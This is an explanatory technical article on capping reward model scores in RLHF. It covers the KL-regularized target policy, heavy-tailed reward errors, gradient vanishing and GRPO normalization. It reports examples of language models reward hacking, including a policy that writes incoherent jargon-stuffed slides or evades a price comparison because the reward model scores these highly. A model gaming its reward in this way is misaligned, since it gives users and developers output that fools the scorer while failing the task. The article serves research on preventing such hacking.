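# Capping reward model scores: what happens when outputs reach the ceiling, and whether the cap limits reward hacking

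## How a reward model's score reaches the policy, and where a cap is applied

In reinforcement learning for language models, reward capping sets a ceiling on the score a response can earn. Any response that would score above the ceiling gets the ceiling score instead. Developers use capping against reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring rather than by giving better responses. A cap takes one line of code, but its effects depend on the rest of the training setup, most of which comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

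*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, divides the method into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a second network, the reward model. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model toward higher scores. Researchers call the language model in this last step the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers also keep in memory a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, for comparison.

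### From comparisons to a score

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, but few could say whether an answer deserves a 6.2 or a 7.1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, gives an example from a public dataset. Someone asked two chatbots who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second answer.

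A reward model learns from thousands of such pairs. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with a small linear one, which turns the network's final internal state into a single number, the raw score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, links these scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

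The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

Only the difference between two scores appears in the formula. Adding 3 to every score therefore changes neither the choices the reward model predicts nor how well it fits the data. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because raters compare answers to the same prompt. A raw score of 5 therefore means nothing by itself. For this reason, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared reward models of different sizes in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

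Adding the same arbitrary constant to every score doesn't affect ordinary training, but it does change which scores a cap lowers. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 4 and 6, and another scores them 7 and 9. Both pairs differ by 2, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same preference probability for each. A cap of 5 changes the first pair to 4 and 5 and the second to 5 and 5, so only the first model's scores still separate the answers.

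The formula also sets no upper limit on the scores, although the win probability it computes from them cannot exceed one. A linear layer can output any real number, and the training loss keeps shrinking, ever more slowly, as the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers widens. This matters once the score becomes a reward, because training on the raw score counts an increase in the gap from 5 to 10 as much as an increase from 0 to 5. The first increase raises the predicted chance of winning by less than one percentage point, while the second raises it from 50% to over 99%.

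### One response through a training step

In the reinforcement learning stage, developers look for the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is included because the reward model's scores are imperfect, especially for responses unlike those it was trained on.

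*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives pseudo-code for such a training loop, and a cap fits into it easily. The policy samples a response to a prompt, and the reward model gives the response a raw score. The cap applies to this raw score alone, before the code subtracts the KL penalty for drifting from the reference model. The code estimates the penalty from the sampled response as β times the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The cap therefore limits the reward model's score but not the KL penalty. *ODIN* (2024), a paper on reward models that favor long answers, uses the same order.

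The advantage is the reward minus an estimate of the reward the policy should expect on that prompt. If the policy usually gets 4, a reward of 4.7 gives a positive advantage, and the update raises the probability of the response. If it usually gets 6, the same reward gives a negative advantage, and the update lowers that probability. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the update.

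In an invented example, the raw score is 8, the cap is 5, the log-ratio between policy and reference model is 60, and β is 0.005, the value in most of Fu and colleagues' runs.

| Step | No cap | Cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Score after the cap | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| After a KL penalty of 0.3 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| Expected reward | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Advantage | 3.7 | 0.7 |

The capped update still favors the response, but it is about a fifth as strong as the uncapped update. The table simplifies by treating the response as a single action and holding the expected reward fixed. Many programs instead apply the KL penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the last token. In a real run, the expected reward is estimated from capped rewards, so it would gradually fall too.

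Algorithms differ mainly in where the expected reward comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard choice in early RLHF, trains an additional network called the critic, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without a critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

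advantage of response i = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Every token in a response then gets that same advantage. Another difference Lambert notes is that standard GRPO adds the KL penalty directly to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The group comparison therefore uses only the capped scores, with no penalty to separate two responses that both reach the cap.

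### When the score and the quality part ways

A policy trained this way gets better at getting high scores from the reward model, and for a while it usually gets better at the task too. Past some point, training leads to what researchers call overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while the true quality it is supposed to measure levels off and falls.

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of it. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human raters. They used its judgments to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed the curve

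gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each setting. On this curve the gold score peaks where log d equals a/b − 1, and any further movement away from the starting policy makes the responses worse by the gold standard.

Four years after that work, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still finds overoptimization in RLHF, in direct preference optimization (which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model), and in methods that only pick the best of several outputs. According to the survey, retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each round.

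Still, a flawed reward model does not always produce the rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every response correctly, so choosing the best of n responses by its score does no systematic harm. The damage comes from errors that favor the responses that optimization makes more common.

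Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with plain PPO and no limit on the score. On test prompts, the raw score kept rising while the win rate fell. After one pass through the data, the policy won 0.37% of comparisons against its starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with another language model as judge. Its average response length had more than doubled.

One prompt asked for an introduction slide and an overview slide for a talk on chip design in aerospace and defence. The trained policy's reply told the user to "fuse captivating cosmic threads VELCRO-ing silicon's sacred architectural realm" and went on to mention nebulae, celestial gardens and "holographic compass landmarks". The text is nearly meaningless but contains many technical and aerospace-related words. Fu and colleagues classify it as incoherent text stuffed with phrases that the reward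 model scores highly.

In a second, less bizarre example, from a model trained on a different dataset, a user asked for a price comparison between a trip to the Caribbean and a trip to Las Vegas. The policy wrote fluent paragraphs about beaches, snorkeling and spa services but never compared the prices.

### The cap, and other things called clipping

The simplest cap replaces the raw score r with

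min(r, c)

where c is the ceiling. Fu and colleagues test this form, with a ceiling of 5.0 in one run. Scores below c pass through unchanged, however low they are. *ODIN* uses a two-sided version,

clip(r, −c, c)

which also raises any score below −c up to −c. A disastrous response then costs no more than a fairly bad one. The symmetric range makes most sense when typical scores lie near zero, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not guarantee and developers have to arrange. Both forms are hard caps, with a fixed ceiling and a sharp corner. Other designs move the ceiling during training, or flatten the score gradually with a curve such as the sigmoid (a soft cap).

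PPO has its own clip, which limits changes in token probabilities rather than reward scores. PPO often takes several gradient steps on each batch of sampled responses, and it clips the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability at sampling to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, once the updates have made a well-rewarded token 20% more likely, that token stops contributing to the gradient until the next batch. The ratio starts again from 1 with each batch, so the policy can still change a lot over many batches, and training still most strongly favors responses with absurdly high scores. Gradient clipping, a separate technique, shrinks the whole parameter update when its length exceeds a limit, regardless of the rewards behind it.

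Fu and colleagues use ratio clipping with ε = 0.2, gradient clipping at a norm of 5, and caps on the reward in one set of experiments. These are separate settings, but they interact in practice. In the tuning experiments of *ODIN*, tighter ratio clipping reduced hacking when the reward had no cap, but the best ε was harder to identify once reward clipping was on.

### What developers hope for, and why it may not work

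The argument for a cap is that it removes the extra reward for unusually high scores. If the slide text scores 12 and a sensible outline scores 5, a ceiling of 5 removes the slide text's entire lead. The KL penalty may then favor the sensible outline, which the reference model was far more likely to write. *ODIN* gives a similar rationale, that clipping ignores the excess reward a policy might get by hacking. Fu and colleagues add a reason specific to PPO: very large rewards make the critic's predictions harder to learn, and a poor critic produces erratic advantages.

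A cap may discard useful information along with the outliers. Because it depends only on the score, it treats an excellent answer with a score of 9 the same as a hacked one with a score of 9. If c is low, or the policy has become good, most sampled responses may reach the ceiling and receive the same reward, which is called saturation. The update then can't use the scores to favor one of these responses over another. *ODIN* reports a version of this problem, in which a ceiling of 1 could hinder learning because the policy gained nothing from finding better-scoring responses. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that bounding the reward helps against hacking but is not enough, since much depends on how the rewards inside the bound are arranged.

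The other doubt is older and in some ways more serious. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, listed reward capping among its possible remedies and said it could prevent "extreme low-probability, high-payoff strategies". It also described a case that a cap cannot prevent, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes and collects the ordinary reward for a clean room. The same passage warned that a cap may have to apply to total reward rather than each step's reward, which matters for tasks where a policy can collect many rewards. The Caribbean answer may be the closer analogy for language models. A long, pleasant evasion does not obviously need an extreme score to beat an honest reply, and if it can reach the ceiling, it receives the maximum reward.

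## What a cap changes in the policy that training aims for

For any reward model, reference model and β, exactly one policy maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty, and a short formula describes it. A real run may never reach this policy, because the gradient can fade during training. The formula still shows which policy training aims for and how a cap changes it.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

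Take a single prompt, and write R(y) for the training reward of response y, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) over all possible responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the training objective turns it into

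expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence on the right is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest at π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(R/β) as the evidence and π* as the updated belief. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier, the usual calculus method for maximizing under a constraint, and says it holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic correctness check.

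A cap replaces R(y) with min(r(y), c), so the target becomes

π_c(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(min(r(y), c)/β)

In the Bayesian reading, a raw score of 12 is now no stronger evidence for a response than a raw score of c. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and leaves the odds between them:

π_c(y₁)/π_c(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((min(r₁, c) − min(r₂, c))/β)

If two responses both reach the cap, they get the same reward, so the policy that training aims for keeps the odds they had under the reference model. For example, if the reference model is 1,000 times more likely to write a clear answer than a string of impressive jargon, and both reach the cap, the capped policy keeps that 1,000-to-1 ratio. This only helps against exploits that the reference model rarely produces, because the cap doesn't make common exploits rare.

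If y₂ scores below the cap, y₁ can gain on it by a factor of at most exp((c − r₂)/β). With β at 0.5 and a cap of 4, no response can gain more than a factor of about 400 on a response that scores 1. Without the cap, a response that scores 12 would gain a factor of about 3.6 billion on the same response. The limit rises as r₂ falls, because min(r, c) has no floor. The two-sided clip from the previous section limits the factor to exp(2c/β) for every pair.

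As β goes to zero, the probability of every response scoring below the cap c also goes to zero, and the target policy becomes the reference model conditioned on scoring at least c. A developer could get the same distribution without training by sampling from the reference model and returning the first response that reaches the cap. Without a cap, the target policy would instead put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, however strange that response is.

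The target policy in some real training runs is close to this limit. At the β of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues mostly used, scoring 0.1 below the cap cuts a response's odds relative to a response at the cap by a factor of nearly 500 million.

The cap also limits how far the capped target can move from the reference model. Let p be the share of reference-model responses that reach the cap. These responses alone contribute p × exp(c/β) to Z, so the capped target can't make any response more than 1/p times as likely as under the reference model. For example, if one response in ten reaches the cap, no response becomes more than ten times as likely. This bound holds for every β and keeps the target's KL divergence from the reference model below log(1/p).

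The blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* lists two ways to keep a flawed reward from ruining the result. One is a bounded reward, and the other is a limit of this kind, which the post compares to quantilizers. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed in 2016, picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted model's outputs instead of taking the best one. As β approaches zero, capping the reward produces a quantilizer whose fraction is p.

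### An example with four kinds of response

In this invented example, β is 0.5. Of the reference model's responses, 90% are ordinary, 9.9% are good, about 0.1% are excellent and 0.001% are exploits. The last three columns give each type's share of the target policy.

| Type | Reference model | Raw score | No cap | Cap of 4 | No cap, if the exploit did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 0.003% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
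| Good | 9.9% | 4 | 0.1% | 96.8% | 91.2% |
| Excellent | 0.099% | 5 | 0.008% | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| Exploit | 0.001% | 12 | 99.9% | 0.01% | – |

Each weight is the reference probability times exp(score/0.5), and each share is the weight divided by the column's total. Without a cap, the exploit's weight is 0.00001 × exp(24), or about 265,000, while the good responses' weight is 0.099 × exp(8), or about 295. The exploit therefore gets almost all of the policy's probability, although the reference model almost never wrote it. A cap of 4 lowers the exploit's weight to 0.03, which makes its share about ten times its share under the reference model. This is the most the 1/p limit allows, since a tenth of reference responses reach the cap.

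The KL penalty discourages rare exploits, but it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. The exploit is 9,900 times rarer than the good responses, and it becomes more likely than they are once its score exceeds theirs by more than β × log 9,900, which is 4.6 points at a β of 0.5. At a β of 0.005, a margin of 0.05 points is enough.

Excellent responses would make up 6.7% of the policy's outputs if the exploit did not exist, but the cap leaves them at about 1%. The cap lowers their score from 5 to 4, so they stay 100 times rarer than good responses, as they were in the reference model. A cap of 5 would restore them to 6.7% and let the exploit rise only to 0.07%. This works because there is a wide gap between the scores of the excellent responses and the exploit, and because we know where that gap lies in this example.

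### When a few scores are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a distribution of errors instead of a single exploit. It writes the raw score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error, and finds that the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

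Their central theorem is that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite average, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average and a KL divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs one by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of scores above t to k/t, for some constant k. Each of these scores is at least t, so the average rises by roughly k or more. The KL divergence is about (k/t) × log(1/P), where P is the original probability of exceeding t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls toward zero as t rises.

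Suppose a developer wants to raise the average score by at least 10, and the chance of a score above t before training is t⁻³, a power law. With t at 1,000, raising that chance to 1% is enough, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). With t at 100,000, raising it to 0.01% is enough, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.002 nats. If the chance before training is e^(−t) instead, the KL divergence is about 10 nats in both cases.

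Kwa and colleagues then extend the result to language models, where each step appends one token and the reward depends only on the finished text. If scores under the reference model are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high expected reward with almost no KL penalty. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that close to the reference model has nearly the same average quality. They call unbounded reward without improved quality "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it. The argument does not require error and quality to be independent.

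Such a policy would look normal most of the time but very rarely produce a response with an absurdly high score. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* warned that this could make the policy hard to distinguish from the reference model. A commenter objected that training would have to sample the extreme responses to learn them, and that they would then stand out as outliers. This is a strong objection for ordinary RLHF, where developers can log every score.

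A cap prevents this outcome because a rare response can no longer score high enough to make up for its rarity. In the four-type example, the reference model's average score is about 1.3. Moving 1% of the policy's probability to the exploit adds about 0.03 to the KL penalty. Without a cap, the move raises expected reward by 0.11. With a cap of 4, it raises expected reward by only 0.027, slightly less than the added penalty. The cap also guarantees that a best policy exists, because it keeps Z at or below exp(c/β). Without it, heavy-tailed scores make Z infinite and the objective has no maximum.

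The cap has to apply to each score, not to the average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that passes the policy's average reward through a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, and then subtracts the KL penalty. Suppose the bound is 5. A policy that scores 1 on 99.9% of responses and 4,001 on the rest averages 5 and gets the full bounded reward. If the reward distribution has heavy tails, the policy can do this with almost no KL penalty. Once the average reaches the bound, the policy can improve the objective only by moving closer to the reference model, so all near-optimal policies have roughly the reference model's quality. If the cap of 5 applies to each score instead, the same policy averages 1.004, barely more than a policy that always scores 1.

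Kwa and colleagues argue that a fixed limit on the KL divergence is not a safe substitute for a cap either. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme its exploits are. Once it reaches the KL limit, the policy can still raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme and lowering the quality of its responses to stay within the limit. A cap on each score removes the gain from more extreme exploits.

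But bounding the reward can itself distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true reward is heavy-tailed because financial returns are. If developers clip the agent's profits, its reward no longer distinguishes a large loss from a ruinous one.

### What raising the cap does

In the small-β limit, the capped policy is the reference model conditioned on a score of at least c. Kwa and colleagues study this kind of selection as a second model of optimization, in which they condition on U being at least t and let t grow. If we set t to the cap c, their theorems describe how average quality changes as a developer raises the cap.

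Under heavy-tailed error, average quality returns to that of the reference model as the cap rises. (The theorem requires a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails, and high quality must be much rarer than large errors.) Nearly every response that reaches a very high cap gets there because of a huge error, and the error carries no information about quality. A very low cap also barely changes the reference model, because almost every response reaches it. Any benefit therefore comes from caps in between.

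If the error has a light enough tail, as in a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps growing as the cap rises, so a cap only reduces quality. For example, when error and quality are both normal with equal variance, half of any extra score reflects extra quality, however high the score. An earlier blog post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, drew the same contrast. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separately proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal.

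Quality often has an upper limit, for instance when an answer is either right or wrong. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) analyzes this case for best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Its results on the quality of responses with extreme scores apply equally as a cap rises. With normal errors, quality approaches its maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off between the reference average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it falls back to the reference average.

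All these results on conditioning assume that the error is independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues concede that this seems false in practice, and light tails alone are not enough without it. In their counterexample, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes normally distributed errors on responses with quality between −1 and 1 but none on the others. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet a very high score now almost always belongs to a middling response, because only middling responses receive large errors. Average quality cannot then grow without limit as the threshold rises. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0. It should be 1, because the best of the middling responses need the smallest errors to pass.)

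Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe a more realistic version of the problem, in which correct and incorrect responses both have normally distributed scores. Correct responses score higher on average, but incorrect ones vary more. As the number of samples grows, best-of-N first improves and then gets worse, because the most extreme scores come from incorrect responses.

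The same thing happens to a cap. In a hypothetical case, half of the reference model's responses are correct. Correct responses score 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Cap | Share of responses at or above the cap that are correct |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 2% |

None of the tails in this example is heavy, and the reward model ranks most pairs correctly, but with a cap of 8, training would still aim for a policy that is almost always wrong. Gui and colleagues proved more generally that the quality of outputs with extreme scores approaches the quality level where the reward model's errors vary most. If that level is below average, conditioning on a high enough score gives worse outputs than picking at random.

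Dependence between error and quality isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, showed that when quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, average quality still rises with the threshold, whatever the correlation. In their heavy-tailed example, however, large errors occur with low quality, and raising the threshold drives quality to its minimum.

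### Measurements of reward model tails

Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts sampled from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify.

Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 2 points above average, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would increase KL by more than 13 nats and expected reward by less than 0.03 points. They concluded that open reward models were probably light-tailed.

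If so, heavy tails can't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is dependence between error and quality, with large errors falling on responses that are bad for other reasons. They don't rule out that a better search would find heavier tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had them.

More recent work mostly reaches the same conclusion about ordinary text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. At the power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of responses stays the same. They trained a small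 model on these scores with GRPO and a KL penalty. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the training reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. This is good evidence for the main idea behind a cap, because stretching the gaps between high scores caused the collapse without changing which response the reward model preferred.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model, which received raw token numbers without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's score again rose and then fell. The attack shows that extreme scores exist and that training can reach them. But the theorem is about how often the reference model produces such scores, and ordinary RLHF does not give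 a reward model text in this form.

The heaviness of a tail is also easy to misjudge. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared a language model with a noisier version of itself, with outputs scored by a toxicity classifier. With 2,000 prompts the tails seemed to differ clearly in heaviness, but with 30,000 the difference shrank by a factor of about 30. The classifier's scores run from 0 to 1, and fitting them directly made light tails look heavy. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, reported tails from light to heavy across 500 prompts, but their scores also ran from 0 to 1, after rescaling. A heavy tail in their sense means that many responses score near the maximum, which resembles saturation more than a few enormous scores.

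Gui and colleagues avoid the problem by directly measuring the quality of the highest-scoring responses. They take the average correctness of responses above a given score quantile and subtract the average for the prompt. For a cap at that quantile, the difference is how much the small-β capped policy would improve on the reference model's average correctness. On public data covering five tasks, including mathematics and code, best-of-N selection rarely got worse as N grew, and only in code generation. However, the data had 32 responses per prompt, so an exploit as rare as the one in the four-type example would turn up about once in 3,000 prompts.

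## What happens to the gradient when most samples reach the cap

The target policy is where perfect optimization would end. Actual training takes small steps, each following an estimate of the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the objective fastest. The reward affects that direction only through differences in reward between responses, and a cap removes some of those differences.

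### Why equal rewards cancel

For a single prompt, the gradient of expected reward is

∇(expected reward) = E[R(y) × ∇ log π(y)]

where E is the average over responses sampled from the policy. The vector ∇ log π(y) is the parameter change that makes response y more likely, so each sampled response raises its own probability in proportion to its reward. But the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one. No parameter change can raise all of them, and the vectors average to exactly zero:

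E[∇ log π(y)] = 0

If every response earns c, the gradient is c × 0, whether c is 5 or 5,000.

The same fact shows which responses matter under a cap. The capped reward min(r, c) equals c minus the shortfall, max(c − r, 0). The constant c cancels, which leaves

∇(expected capped reward) = −E[max(c − r(y), 0) × ∇ log π(y)]

Responses that reach the cap no longer appear in the formula. Training lowers the probability of each response below the cap in proportion to its shortfall, and the responses at the cap gain that probability. If only one response in 1,000 falls short, the whole training signal comes from that response.

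The responses at the cap don't gain equally, though. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number (a logit) per response, the log-odds between two responses at the cap change at a rate of (π₁ − π₂) × (c − average reward), where π₁ and π₂ are their current probabilities and c is the cap. The more common response, whether or not it is an exploit, therefore becomes even more likely relative to the rarer one, until the KL penalty restores the odds they had under the reference model.

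### The theorems on reward spread

The gradient fades gradually as rewards converge. Since a constant cancels, we can subtract the average reward from R, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

size of gradient ≤ C × std(R)

where std is the standard deviation and C depends on the policy but not on the reward. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, use this bound in a study of language model agents. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had proved a related bound with an explicit constant:

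size of gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × std(R)^(2/3)

Here L is the response length in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the scores for the next token. The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1, but it applies to any bounded range after rescaling. A two-sided clip keeps rewards in a bounded range, but a one-sided cap does so only if raw scores have a lower limit. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100.

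The average reward doesn't appear in the bound. The gradient vanishes whether the tied responses are all excellent, all mediocre or all exploits.

Razin and colleagues focused mostly on cases where a pretrained model misunderstands a task and all its responses earn about the same low reward. To check that the gradient caused the poor learning, rather than a failure to sample good responses, they ran controlled experiments on classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained a network to spread its probability over several labels for each example, then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was outside that set. Reward-based training made little progress on those examples, while supervised training on the correct label quickly succeeded. The same thing happened when the tied answers started with a fairly high reward,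 which is closer to what a cap produces.

They also showed that the result carries over to PPO if the advantages are exact. The Adam optimizer doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the update for the whole batch, so a prompt with nearly tied rewards still contributes little compared with the others. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, plain PPO reached a training reward of 0.101. Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or a bonus for varied outputs gave at most 0.080, while supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.537.

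In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) later proved that the training time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds for progress on any measure, including true quality, however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

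Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. One training reward ranked every pair of responses exactly as ArmoRM did but squeezed the scores closer together, which gave it a variance of 0.111 under the starting policy. Five ordinary reward models had variances from 0.314 to 0.630, although they agreed with ArmoRM on only 59% to 66% of pairs from that policy. The squeezed reward improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Across all the rewards tested, the gain in true quality after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

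The advantage of high variance did not last. With longer training on the ordinary reward models, true quality leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. A flatter reward slows both useful learning and exploitation, so a capped run may look safer than an uncapped run of the same length partly because its policy has moved less. Comparing the two at equal KL divergence would help separate this effect from any protection the cap itself provides.

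Razin and colleagues also proved that the same reward model can produce high reward variance for one policy and low variance for another. A cap can likewise leave high variance at the start of training and very little once the policy has improved. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phone apps, reports this pattern for an uncapped task reward. During GRPO training, more and more of the advantages were close to zero, especially in groups whose average reward was close to 1.

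### Near-ties in GRPO

The Pythia experiment used an algorithm that subtracts an average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which changes the effect of a cap. The groups below are invented examples with eight responses each.

| Rewards in the group | GRPO advantages | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Seven at the cap of 5, one at 4.9 | +0.38 and −2.65 | +0.0125 and −0.0875 |
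| Seven at the cap of 5, one at 2 | +0.38 and −2.65 | +0.375 and −2.625 |
| All eight at the cap of 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the mean is 4.9875 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the small differences by about 30. In the second row, the standard deviation is 30 times larger, but the advantages are the same. Whenever one response in a group of G scores lower than the rest and the rest are tied, its advantage is −√(G − 1) and each of the others gets 1/√(G − 1), regardless of the size of the gap.

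The same arithmetic can cancel a cap's effect on an exploit. Suppose seven ordinary responses score 4.9 and an exploit scores 12. A cap of 5 cuts the exploit's lead from 7.1 points to 0.1, but GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of +2.65 with or without the cap, because the other seven scores are identical in both cases. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the cap would reduce the advantage from 6.2 to 0.09. With GRPO, the cap weakens the push toward the exploit only when other responses also reach the cap, because they then get the same reward as the exploit.

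Dividing by the standard deviation also makes GRPO match the target policy in the previous section less closely. Standard GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss, so the division scales the reward differences but not the penalty. Multiplying those differences by 30 therefore has the same effect as dividing β by 30 for that prompt.

Programs add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derived the resulting sum of squared advantages for a group of size G with standard deviation s:

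sum of squared advantages = G × s² / (s + ε)²

They point out that the sum goes to zero as s does. But it stays close to G until s is nearly as small as ε. If ε is 0.0001, the only response below the cap has to come within about 0.0003 points of it before its advantage falls by half. A group under a hard cap therefore effectively gives a full-strength update until all its responses reach the cap, after which it gives no update.

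This matters much less with correct-or-incorrect rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, explains that dividing by the standard deviation makes nearly unanimous groups, such as one split seven to one, "louder". But a seven-to-one split of zeros and ones still has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that with groups of eight, the division changes the relative weight of such groups by a factor of at most 1.51.

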